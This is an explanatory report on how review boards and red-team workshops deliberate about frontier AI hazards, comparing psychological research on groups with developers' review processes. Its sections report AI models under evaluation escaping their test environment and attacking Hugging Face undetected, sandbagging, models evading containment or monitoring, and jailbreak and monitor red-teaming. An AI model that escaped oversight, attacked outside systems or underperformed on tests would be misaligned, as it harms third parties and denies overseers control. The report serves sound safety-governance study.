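# How to structure group deliberation for frontier AI hazard identification and risk review

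## What review boards and red-team workshops do, and three ways to run a group

Companies that develop frontier AI models rely on groups of people to identify what harm a new model could do and judge whether it is safe enough to train further, use or release. Frontier models are general-purpose models about as capable as any that exist at the time. They can write software, answer laboratory questions and operate a computer for hours, and hardly anyone knows enough about biology, computer security and a model's test record to assess it alone. The quality of the assessment therefore depends partly on how the group works. Psychologists have compared groups with individuals since the late nineteenth century, and most of the evidence on running groups well comes from their experiments, usually with students and small problems that have known answers.

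Review boards and red-team workshops do two jobs, hazard identification and risk review. Hazard identification means listing the ways a model could cause serious harm, before anyone judges how likely they are. Much of it happens in red-team workshops, where people look for harmful behaviour or failure paths in a model, or holes in the argument that it is safe. Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find its faults before someone else does. Risk review means judging from the evidence whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. A review board usually does this. It is a standing group that either decides on training, use and release or advises the people who do. A board will often ask whether the model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer has promised stronger protection. It will also ask whether the safeguards are good enough.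 Safeguards are measures that make harm less likely or less severe, such as a filter that blocks instructions for making nerve agents. OpenAI and Anthropic both run reviews of this kind.

A good list of hazards contains many different items. Reviewers can strike out a poor item in a few minutes, but nobody tests for a hazard that is missing from the list. A risk review has to produce one sound judgement, and the evidence for it may be divided among several people. The psychologist Ivan Steiner made a similar distinction between group tasks in 1972. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck (2012) explain in *Group Performance and Leadership* that, in his scheme, a task is additive if the group's result is the sum of what its members produce, and disjunctive if the group must choose one of several proposals. Their examples are brainstorming for additive tasks and problem-solving for disjunctive ones.

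Adding people helps the two kinds of task differently. If everyone contributes equally and without overlap, twice as many people can produce a list twice as long. For a problem that each person has a 50% chance of solving alone, the chance that at least one of n people solves it is 1 − 0.5ⁿ, which is 75% for two people and 87.5% for three. With twenty people it is above 99.999%, and a twenty-first adds almost nothing. By then the difficulty is getting the group to adopt the right answer once somebody has it.

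### Interacting groups, nominal groups and Delphi

In an interacting group, as in an ordinary meeting, people talk freely and produce one joint answer. *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets* (Graefe and Armstrong, 2010) tested this format with students, mostly in groups of four to six, who sat around a table, discussed ten factual questions and filled in one shared questionnaire. They did not have to write down their own answers before the discussion. Members of an interacting group speak one at a time, choose what to share, and can see who is speaking and how the others react. If a member keeps a doubt to himself, the group has no record of it.

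In a nominal group, members work alone and somebody combines their answers without any discussion. In the standard brainstorming experiment, as Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck describe it, each person writes down ideas in a separate room, and the experimenter then merges the lists and removes duplicates. A developer could do this by email, asking twelve people to send the hazards they identify to one colleague without copying in the others. The colleague takes the mean or median if the question calls for a number, and counts votes if it calls for yes or no.

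The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, lets members learn from one another without meeting. *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting such studies, lists the method's three central tenets as anonymity, iteration and controlled feedback. *How to use the nominal group and Delphi techniques* (McMillan, King and Tully, 2016) describes the usual procedure. In the first round, panel members rate a series of statements, often on a nine-point scale, and write comments, for instance to explain a rating or object to a statement. The organisers then compile the answers and send out a second questionnaire, which repeats each statement alongside the member's own earlier rating, the panel's median and a selection of the comments, without names. Members then keep or change their ratings. Studies typically have two rounds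 because people drop out of longer ones.

The feedback panellists receive varies a good deal from one Delphi to another. Graefe and Armstrong's software showed every individual estimate with its confidence interval and all the comments, whereas some panels receive only a median and a few remarks chosen by the organiser. This matters in a risk review because a remark the organiser leaves out could be the only warning. Speed also varies. McMillan and colleagues put the minimum for two rounds by questionnaire at up to 30 days, but Graefe and Armstrong fitted two rounds into a one-hour session at computers.

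A fourth procedure, the nominal group technique, has a confusing name because its members do talk, so it is not a nominal group in the sense above. *The Nominal Group Technique* (Poling, 2009) gives a script for it, adapted from a 1975 handbook by the technique's inventors. Five to nine people sit together and silently write down their own answers for four to eight minutes. They then take turns reading out one idea each, without defending it, while the leader writes it on a chart in the member's own words. The turns continue until the lists run out. Members may pass, and may add ideas prompted by someone else's item. The group then discusses each item for about two minutes, only to clarify what it means. Finally, each member picks the five most important items, writes each on a card and ranks them privately from 5 (most important) to 1.

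Poling also allows a quicker vote with sticky dots on the chart, but warns that people may feel pressure to put a dot on a supervisor's idea. He advises against adding up the ranks. In his example, four members give one item a 2 and three 1s, while a single member gives another item a 5, so both total five. Poling would pay more attention to the item with four votes, which makes sense for planning a public programme. But in a hazard workshop, the lone 5 might come from the only virologist in the room, and somebody should ask about it.

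Researchers do not use the names of these methods consistently, and a reader who misses this will misread the evidence. Graefe and Armstrong's "nominal groups" wrote estimates alone, talked, and then wrote estimates again. The "Nominal" groups in Boje and Murnighan's *A Test of the Nominal and Delphi Techniques* (1978) also held short discussions between rounds. The findings from both studies apply to structured meetings and provide little evidence about people who never meet.

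The discussion step can undo some of what the silent writing achieves. In *The Acute Susceptibility of Nominal Grouping to Negativity*, Burton (1987) asked 28 students how to improve campus parking and had them vote before and after the discussion. Two of the students secretly worked for him and spoke against two chosen ideas, which fell from fifth and sixth place in the first vote to eighth and ninth in the second. Across the ideas, a minute of favourable talk was associated with a gain of about 3.1 weighted votes, and a minute of unfavourable talk with a loss of about 4.7. This was one session on one question, and sound criticism ought to move votes. Still, these critics had no special knowledge of parking and objected because they were told to.

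### What to score a group against

To say that a group did well, one needs to say compared with what. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck imagine that one person pulls 100 kg on average and a group of four pulls 105 kg. The group has beaten the individual, and something has plainly gone wrong in it. Researchers use four yardsticks, and a group can pass one while failing the rest:

- The average member, working alone. Meslec, Curşeu and colleagues (2014), in *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together*, call beating this mark weak synergy.
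- The best member, working alone. Beating this one is strong synergy.
- The pooled answers of the same number of people working alone, which is to say a nominal group.
- One person who has all the facts that the members hold between them.

In an invented example, four reviewers working alone list 6, 8, 9 and 13 hazards. Twelve of those 36 entries are duplicates, so the merged list has 24. The same four people list 12 when they talk together for the same length of time. A colleague who has read all four reviewers' notes lists 15. The four then estimate how many of 100 test attacks will get past a safeguard. Their private guesses are 5, 10, 25 and 40, which average 20, and the true number is 22. In discussion they settle on 12, close to the guesses of the two most senior people. The colleague who read the notes estimates 21.

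| | Hazards listed | Error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The four reviewers in discussion | 12 | 10 |
| Average member alone | 9 | 12.5 |
| Best member alone | 13 | 3 |
| Separate answers, pooled | 24 | 2 |
| One person with all the facts | 15 | 1 |

The discussion does better than the average member on both tasks but worse in every other comparison. A developer that compared its meetings only with the average member would conclude that they work.

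The experiment in *The Task Space* had 1,231 people work on 20 varied tasks at three levels of difficulty, either alone or in interacting groups of three or six. Groups beat a randomly chosen individual in 93% of the conditions but beat the best individual in only 26%. The choice of comparison also resolves an apparent contradiction about whether groups are better at listing ideas. On a task of thinking up ways to sort food items into categories, groups produced on average 1.6 times as many ideas as the best of an equal number of people working alone. But if people working alone pooled their ideas and none overlapped, three people could produce up to three times as many as the best of them, and six people up to six times. Overlap would reduce those totals, but probably not to 1.6 times, so pooling separate lists would probably produce more ideas than group discussion.

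Nobody knows beforehand who a group's best member will be, which limits that member's use as a benchmark. The benchmark can also be too low. In a hidden profile, the facts everyone shares favour a worse option, and the better one shows only when members pool the rest, so even the best member may choose wrongly alone. Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012), in *How to achieve synergy in group decision making*, reserve the word synergy for decisions better than the individual members could have made, and hidden profiles give groups the most room to achieve it. The benchmark of one person with all the facts then shows how much better the group could have done with the information it had. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) applied it to teams of AI agents that had to rank survival items. The teams matched or beat their average member but fell short of a single agent that had all the expert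 information.

All four measures need an answer that someone can check. People can rarely check whether a model's risk was acceptable, even years later, so a developer that wants to score its own board would have to use questions with checkable answers, such as how many attacks get through.

### Process loss in listing and in judging

Process loss is the shortfall between what a group achieves and what its members' resources would allow. Steiner thought that groups almost never reach their potential, as *The case of process loss in a variety of tasks* recounts. Later researchers allowed for gains as well, and Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck give the resulting formula:

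actual performance = potential performance − process losses + process gains

In the invented example, the potential for listing is 24 hazards and the group found 12, so the net loss is 12. Part of such a loss comes from weaker effort. People may slacken when no one can tell who contributed what (social loafing), or when their own part seems to make little difference (free-riding). A board of ten that signs one joint report invites both. The rest comes from poor coordination. When people list ideas aloud, the main coordination problem is production blocking, which means that people cannot put forward ideas while someone else is speaking. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck report that brainstorming groups hardly ever produce as many ideas as nominal groups, and that their ideas are no better on average.

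The nominal group has an advantage for listing hazards because merging lists takes almost no judgement and nobody has to win an argument to get an item included. But merging doesn't let one member's fact change another member's conclusion, and a risk review may depend on that. Suppose one reviewer knows that the model scored low on a test of dangerous biology. Another knows that the test software crashed in a third of the runs, but has not seen the scores. Neither has much reason for alarm, and both would vote for release if they voted separately. But their facts together show that the low score may mean very little. To see this, they have to exchange reasons, in speech or in writing.

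Burton read the older studies as showing that interacting groups are better at synthesising and evaluating information, while nominal groups (by which he mostly meant the structured meeting) are better at finding facts and generating ideas. He also thought nominal groups made smaller errors in estimation, so open discussion is not better for every kind of judgement. In Boje and Murnighan's experiment, a plain average of separate people's estimates did at least as well as either structured technique.

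Free discussion can also work poorly for questions of judgement. *The Task Space* found that having a demonstrably correct answer was one of the best predictors of a group doing well at a task, while doubt about whether a solution was right predicted doing poorly. Groups were very good at unscrambling words, and moral reasoning was among their worst tasks. This evidence is only suggestive, because the tasks were short and the researchers did not vary these features one at a time. But a release decision looks much more like moral reasoning than unscrambling words, because nobody in the group can prove that a risk is acceptable.

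When members cannot recognise the right answer on sight, they rely on other cues, such as rank. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck cite a 1954 study by Torrance of US Air Force crews of a pilot, a navigator and a gunner. Crews failed to adopt the correct solution in one case out of ten when the pilot had it before the discussion, and in a third of cases when the gunner did.

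## How AI developers organise hazard identification and release reviews

At OpenAI and Anthropic, specialists test a model and write up the results, a few people judge its risk largely from those reports, and someone senior decides. At each handover, information can be lost and rank can start to outweigh evidence.

### From test results to a decision at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the company's rules for AI capabilities that could cause severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). Each has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold makes an existing danger much worse, for example by helping a person with basic training to make a known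 biological weapon. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of danger, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended computer systems with no human help. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it also requires them during development.

Much of the hazard identification happens before there is a particular model to review. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible path from the capability to severe harm, evaluators must be able to measure the capability, and the harm must be severe, new compared with what the tools of about 2021 allowed, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Some capabilities that miss a criterion go on a second list for further research. In 2025 that list included sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test,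 and the ability to undermine safeguards.

Requiring hazards to be measurable keeps the list usable, because nobody can set a threshold for something they can't measure. But the requirement also makes it harder to list hazards that have no test yet, which are the ones a workshop most needs to catch. The research list includes some of them, though without thresholds. OpenAI draws on its own research and, where it sees fit, on academics, independent experts, industry bodies and the US government. It does not say how it combines their suggestions, or whether anyone lists hazards alone before seeing the company's own list.

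Once a model is nearly ready, staff run it through automated tests called Scalable Evaluations. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score OpenAI set in advance as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical capability. Staff test a version that almost never refuses a request and give it the best available scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks), because a determined attacker would seek both. They record the scores in a Capabilities Report, along with any observations that should affect how people interpret them.

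The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive", which might involve red-teaming by experts, laboratory studies or tests by an outside organisation. If the scores stayed below the indicative thresholds, the group may decide that a deep dive isn't needed.

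The people who ran a test are the most likely to doubt a low score. If the test software crashed in a third of the runs, for example, the advisory group would learn of it only if the people compiling the report thought it worth including or a member asked. However, OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, which should make the group more receptive to such doubts.

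For a model that needs safeguards, staff also write a Safeguards Report. They identify the plausible ways the harm could occur in the planned release, match each with safeguards, and choose a measure and a required level for every safeguard. In a hypothetical example, a user might split a dangerous laboratory procedure into forty innocent-looking questions. The safeguard might be a filter that reads the whole conversation, and it might be required to catch 95% of such attempts. This step is a narrower form of hazard identification, in which staff list the routes to a harm that is already known.

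The Safeguards Report also contains an assessment of the remaining risk and any notable limits of the information. All members of the advisory group therefore receive the same risk assessment along with the evidence. They could write down their own estimates before reading the assessment, then check how much it changed them. OpenAI doesn't say whether they do this.

The group then weighs the model's capability, the account of how harm could occur, the effectiveness of the safeguards, and the risk that other companies' models already pose. It can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or judge the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or different release conditions. OpenAI wants these requests to be as targeted as possible and to cause as little disruption as possible while still reducing severe risk. This is reasonable, but it means a member who favours a broad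 delay has one more point to argue.

OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, which leadership can renew. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, and the group's recommendation and reasons go to the chief executive or a delegate, who may reject the recommendation. OpenAI does not publish the group's size, its members' names or a voting rule, or say whether members commit to a view before hearing the chair's. It promises to document the group's decision and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation. The group's record could include dissenting opinions, but the framework does not require this.

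The advisory group may also ask independent experts for an opinion on the evidence. These experts may know things that nobody inside the company knows, and they do not have to worry about a colleague's launch date. But the group decides whether to ask them, so the company gets their knowledge only when insiders already suspect they need it.

### What OpenAI added and reorganised in 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, and the newer document refers to the older one for details of who decides on releases. The advisory group now works with two lists of hazards and two standards of severity.

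| | April 2025 framework | May 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident |
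| Levels | High and Critical | Three tiers for each hazard except harmful manipulation, which has none yet |

An attack that killed 300 people would count as severe under the May 2026 document but not under the April 2025 definition. Two reviewers could therefore disagree about whether a risk is severe because each is correctly applying a different definition. It would help for the chair to announce which one applies before anyone offers an estimate.

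In the newer document, OpenAI also commits to writing a justification whenever it accepts a model's risk, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. A later reviewer can check "acceptable as long as the model has no internet access" against events much more easily than "acceptable" alone. However, OpenAI writes the justification after hearing the advisory group's recommendation, so it records the company's conclusion but not what each member thought beforehand.

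OpenAI also changed who prepares the evidence. Its Preparedness team had assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded this team at the end of July. OpenAI denies disbanding the team and says its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

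TNW makes a fair case for each arrangement. A central team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them, and a specialist who sits with the engineers may notice problems earlier. But no single team now has an overview of all the risks, which matters because some risks span several subjects. In an example from OpenAI's own framework, a model good enough at hacking to get past its containment or monitoring could damage the company's ability to track every other risk. The cybersecurity lead might know that a model can do this, while the biology lead knows which experiments rely on the containment. Jain's office or the advisory group could connect the two facts, but somebody has to report both of them there.

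### The Hugging Face breakout and Astra

Two events in the summer of 2026 tested these arrangements. In the first, OpenAI models under evaluation escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software for other developers. TNW reports that the breakout went on for months before anyone detected it.

After the breakout, OpenAI described its monitoring in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company had concentrated on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning runs (training in which a model learns from rewards), because it judged these the riskiest work. Ranking the hazards was sensible, but it left some training runs and other uses of models with tools unmonitored. OpenAI does not say that this gap led to the breakout, but the models that escaped were under evaluation,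 which was not one of the company's two priorities.

OpenAI has since begun to monitor all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as its Sol model. When the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The teams don't have to agree that there is a danger, so one person's unanswered doubt can be enough to stop the work. The April 2025 framework contains no comparable default for the advisory group.

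The second event concerned Astra, then an unreleased model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It based this on expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations. "Cannot rule out" is a much easier standard to meet than "has reached". It suits a group whose members hold different evidence, because one good reason for doubt is enough, even without majority support. OpenAI notes in its May 2026 framework that it has previously treated models as crossing a threshold on this basis, without direct evidence that they had.

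In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached Critical, and that at that level it would halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. But the April 2025 text was still in force in August 2026. OpenAI drew up stricter security requirements, paused the Astra work that did not meet them and continued some that did. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

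OpenAI has not said who judged the new requirements sufficient for some Astra work to continue. Neither of its two August announcements mentions the Safety Advisory Group. The group may well have been involved, but outsiders can't tell whether it recommended these steps, heard about them afterwards or disagreed with them.

OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold, after gathering more evidence and running further evaluations. Astra was the first OpenAI model to receive that rating.

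The rating describes what a model can do, but a Safeguards Report may also rely on claims about how the model behaves. Under the April 2025 framework, these claims can include that the model has shown almost no sign of deception or scheming, or that it reliably follows instructions. A model can therefore fail such a review even if it is no more capable than its predecessor.

OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported on 18 August 2026. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, still appears to be the latest published version. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that staff should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about risk, as used in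 aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI was still preparing a framework to codify the practice. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's protections at each stage, from research through internal use to public release.

If OpenAI adopts the September proposal, its reviewers will more often judge a model before training continues, when they have less evidence and much of their task is to predict what the model might become. They would have to rely more on their own forecasts, which strengthens the case for collecting each reviewer's forecast separately, as discussed below in the evidence on estimation.

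### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic asks its reviewers to judge an argument. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, the fifth version in under five months. Since February the policy has required Risk Reports. These describe what the company's models can do, how they might cause catastrophe and which protections are in place, then assess the overall risk. The company publishes them with some redactions.

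The reports must also explain whether Anthropic believes the benefits of training or releasing its models justify the risks. OpenAI does not include benefits among the four considerations it gives its advisory group, although its chief executive may consider them. Stating the benefits is honest, since people who release a model presumably believe it does some good. But it makes the group's task harder. A group weighing benefits against risks, such as a cure against a weapon, has no demonstrably correct answer to converge on, and the earlier evidence on group tasks suggests that discussion works poorly in such cases.

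Anthropic's policy covers four situations that call for stronger protection: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Earlier versions tied thresholds to fixed AI Safety Levels. Under its current recommendations for the industry, a developer should make a strong argument that its models are safe. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ widely in what they consider a good assessment. Two people in the same review meeting presumably differ too, and they would save time by agreeing beforehand on what counts as a flaw in the argument.

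Subject experts draft the report and colleagues inside the company give feedback. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, approve it. It then goes to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that selects some of the directors. The drafters have the most evidence, but they take a position before anyone else comments, so the internal reviewers respond to that position instead of forming a view from scratch.

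Since April, the Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report (Anthropic, 2026). It can also approve the choice of reviewers, and Anthropic has to brief it regularly. The power to request a review addresses a weakness in OpenAI's arrangement, where the advisory group chooses whether to hear an independent expert. The power to approve reviewers also helps because a reviewer picked only by the report's drafters might find it awkward to criticise it harshly.

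Anthropic's automated research threshold shows how much these reviews depend on personal judgement. A model would meet it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost. It would also meet it if AI progress were double both the expected rate and the fastest rate Anthropic had previously seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI, and if automation plausibly accounted for much of the doubling. Nobody can determine this from a benchmark. One researcher may know that the models now design experiments well, while another may know that progress came from a larger computing budget.

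An earlier version of the policy had a lower threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but added that ruling it out was becoming harder and needed assessments more subjective than the company would like. The main one was a staff survey of 16 participants. Anthropic reported in the model's system card, the document that accompanies a release, that none of them thought better scaffolding and tools could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

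A survey of colleagues is sensible here because people who use a model every day know things about it that no test captures. Organisers can also collect each person's judgement before anyone hears what the boss thinks. But sixteen people is a very small sample. If 17% of all staff had believed the opposite, a random sample of 16 would have missed them all about one time in twenty (0.83¹⁶ ≈ 0.05). A safety reviewer would also learn more from one researcher who had already handed a junior colleague's whole job to the model than from fifteen who had not tried, so the average view is not really what the reviewer needs. An organiser should follow up the confident "no" answers as carefully as any "yes".

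To avoid relying only on such judgements, Anthropic had promised to write sabotage risk reports for all frontier models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. These reports examine whether a model pursuing its own goals could do serious damage. For a pilot report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, Anthropic obtained reviews from its own Alignment Stress-Testing team, which looks for weaknesses in the company's safety arguments, and from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. Both reviewers accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible, though METR disagreed with parts of the reasoning.

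A show of hands would have recorded two votes in favour and left out METR's objections. The objections are on record because the reviewers wrote separately and gave reasons. If the same weak argument appeared in the next report, for a more capable model, somebody could point to the earlier criticism. However, both reviewers had read the drafters' answer first, so their agreement does not amount to two independent estimates of the risk.

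In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy and found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Omitting these techniques can make a model look weaker than it is. Anthropic says that it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low and that its internal report disclosed the limitations, which at least allowed readers to discount the scores. The company also found that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late, and it lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed work.

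### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds called critical capability levels. When a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case before an external launch. In September 2025 it extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, the company starts with catastrophic outcomes, works back to the scenarios that could produce them, and assesses whether a model would make any of those scenarios possible. OpenAI drew partly on Meta's framework for the five criteria it uses to decide what to track.

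Starting from outcomes should produce a different list of hazards than starting from capabilities. Someone who begins with "a power grid fails for a month" may think of an insider with a grudge, which someone who begins with "the model writes exploits" would probably miss. A workshop could have half its members start from outcomes and half from capabilities, working separately, and then merge their lists.

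### How developers organise red-teaming

Red-team exercises supply much of the evidence in these reports. OpenAI's April 2025 framework describes several forms. To test whether users can jailbreak a model (trick it into giving help it should refuse), experts and automated systems attack it while the company records how often they succeed for a given amount of effort. OpenAI may also offer public bounties for jailbreaks. To test whether monitoring would catch a misbehaving model, red-teamers can impersonate one or train a deliberately hostile one.

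Measuring success against effort makes the results of different exercises comparable. "Nobody broke the filter" could describe a month of work by ten specialists or an afternoon of work by two interns, and a review board can't tell which unless it also knows the effort involved. In the same version of the framework, OpenAI shifted priority from safety drills to continuous red-teaming, which produces such evidence more steadily.

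Anthropic wants its internal red team to be better at finding potential jailbreaks than all the participants in its established bounty programmes combined. Bounty hunters mostly work separately and the company collects their findings, so they resemble a large nominal group. The internal team has better access and can share discoveries. The usual results on listing ideas suggest that the many separate searchers would cover more ground, and a comparison would help show whether the internal team's inside knowledge offsets that advantage. Anthropic would have to publish the number of people and hours on each side for outsiders to learn much from it.

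Outside organisations also test some models. OpenAI promises third-party evaluations of dangerous capabilities if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing and such testing is available and feasible. Outside tests of its safeguards depend on whether high-quality testers exist. For Astra, OpenAI said it would work with government agencies and selected AI safety organisations, and recommend security controls to the testers, since a model that can break into computer systems may endanger the people examining it.

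The results appear under the testers' own names. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections for alignment evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, and another for the institute's tests of how well people can monitor the model. Separate reports let readers see where two testers differ, which a merged summary would hide.

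OpenAI does not say in either of its frameworks how many people take part in a red-teaming exercise, how it chooses them or how long they have. It also does not say whether testers write down the attacks they would try before they learn what others have tried. Red-teamers who all start by reading the same list of known jailbreaks may spend their first day on the same few ideas.

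## Listing hazards alone and in groups that talk

Psychologists have found over decades of brainstorming studies that people nearly always list more ideas alone than in conversation.

Brainstorming began as a set of rules for meetings that the American advertising executive Alex Osborn published in a 1953 book. *From Quantity to Quality* (Rietzschel, 2005) lists the four rules: produce as many ideas as possible, don't criticise, welcome strange ideas, and combine or improve what others have said. Osborn later predicted that the average person could think up twice as many ideas in a group as alone.

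Taylor, Berry and Block tested the prediction at Yale in 1958. They gave three problems to twelve groups of four men and to 48 men who worked alone, all under Osborn's rules, and then sorted the 48 at random into twelve nominal groups. Diehl and Stroebe (1987) recount in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* that the nominal groups had nearly twice as many different ideas as the groups that talked, which is about the predicted ratio but in the opposite direction.

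Diehl and Stroebe list 22 such experiments. Nominal groups produced more ideas in 18 of them, and the other four, all with groups of two, found no difference. Most of the volunteers in this literature are students, but Dunnette, Campbell and Jaastad (1963), in *The effect of group participation on brainstorming effectiveness for 2 industrial samples*, recruited 48 research scientists and 48 advertising staff at the Minnesota Mining and Manufacturing Company. Each person worked on some problems alone and on comparable ones in a group of four. Again, the pooled lists of people working alone contained more ideas than the groups' lists.

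In 1991 Mullen, Johnson and Salas published a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. Groups that talked produced fewer and worse ideas than people working alone. Byron quotes their verdict that the lasting popularity of brainstorming is "unequivocally and substantively misguided". The loss was greater in larger groups, when an experimenter stayed in the room, and when people spoke their ideas into a recorder instead of writing them down. Of these factors, group size matters most for a hazard workshop, because a developer that wants biologists, security engineers and policy staff in one room can easily end up with a dozen people.

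### Why talking groups list less

Researchers had three explanations for the loss. One was production blocking, since only one person can speak at a time. Another was fear of evaluation, which would make members hold back ideas that colleagues might think foolish, even though the rules forbid criticism. The third was free-riding, since members might contribute less if the experimenter would see only the group's total. Diehl and Stroebe ran four experiments to separate these causes.

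The first experiment tested whether free riding explained why talking groups produced fewer ideas. Forty-eight schoolboys in Tübingen had 15 minutes to suggest ways of improving relations between Germans and foreign "guest workers", either alone or in groups of four. The experimenters told half of them that they would compare each boy's output with someone else's, and the other half that they would look only at the total for four people. If free riding caused the loss, talking groups whose members expected individual comparison should have caught up with the nominal groups, which pooled the ideas of four boys working alone. Expecting individual comparison raised output by about a third in both kinds of group. Nominal groups produced 84 ideas to the talking groups' 32 with it, and 65 to 24 without it.

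The next experiment tested the effect of fear on brainstorming. Thirty-six psychology students brainstormed alone. Some believed that judges behind a one-way mirror were rating their ideas, others that a video of them would be shown to psychology classes, and the rest expected no audience. The students without an audience averaged about 47 ideas per topic, and each of the other two groups averaged about 26. The drop was about as large for harmless topics as for politically awkward ones. But the experiment shows only that fear can reduce the number of ideas a person produces when working alone.

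So a third experiment used the threat of judges on talking groups as well. If members of a group already fear one another's judgment, an extra audience should hurt them less than it hurts people working alone. Diehl and Stroebe found no reliable difference of this kind, and whether people talked or worked alone still accounted for more than 70% of the variation in output. However, the experiment had only 16 groups across eight conditions, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

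In the same experiment, nominal groups produced the most ideas, 102, when members expected their individual output to be compared but not judged. When they also expected judges, the number fell to 66. A workshop organiser might therefore tell participants that someone will count the ideas on each person's list, but not that senior staff will grade them.

The fourth experiment tested blocking directly by making people in separate rooms wait for one another. Each had a microphone and a panel of four lights, one per person. When someone spoke, that person's light came on in every room and went off after 1.5 seconds of silence. In two conditions, people could speak only when no one else's light was on.

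| Condition | Different ideas per four people |
|---|---|
| Ordinary talking group | 56 |
| Separate rooms, had to wait, could hear the others | 38 |
| Separate rooms, had to wait, could not hear the others | 46 |
| Separate rooms, lights on but free to ignore them | 103 |
| Ordinary individual work | 106 |

Waiting cut output by more than half, even when people heard nothing and no group member could hear them, so neither fear of the other members nor distraction by what they said can explain the drop. There were only three groups in each condition, but a separate experiment with 171 students in groups of three, *The Effects of Evaluation and Production Blocking* (1992), had a similar result. Groups with less blocking produced significantly more ideas, while evaluation by outsiders had no significant effect.

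Mullen and colleagues instead thought that the pattern across studies fitted social explanations better than procedural ones such as blocking. Stroebe and Diehl replied that a meta-analysis could not settle the question when the studies in it had hardly ever varied blocking. Their argument is stronger, because the light panels changed almost nothing except the waiting, and the finding that writing reduces the loss fits blocking at least as well as it fits social explanations.

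It is less clear why waiting does so much harm. Talk filled only 73% of the time in the ordinary groups, and members said afterwards that they had had enough time. Diehl and Stroebe suggest that people can hold only a few ideas in mind, so someone waiting to speak stops developing new ones. They also suggest that a person alone with a microphone feels obliged to fill the silence, while a group member can leave that to others. Either way, each person should have a pen and some time when nobody is talking.

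### What helps a group that has to talk

Writing is the simplest remedy. Diehl and Stroebe cite a 1974 experiment in which groups of three produced more ideas when each member wrote down their own than when one member wrote down everyone's. They also cite a 1972 experiment in which groups produced more when members had to speak in a fixed order and say "pass" if they had nothing to offer. The nominal group technique, described earlier, combines writing with taking turns. But in a later review, Stroebe and Diehl found that even the most successful remedies had only brought members up to what they would have achieved alone.

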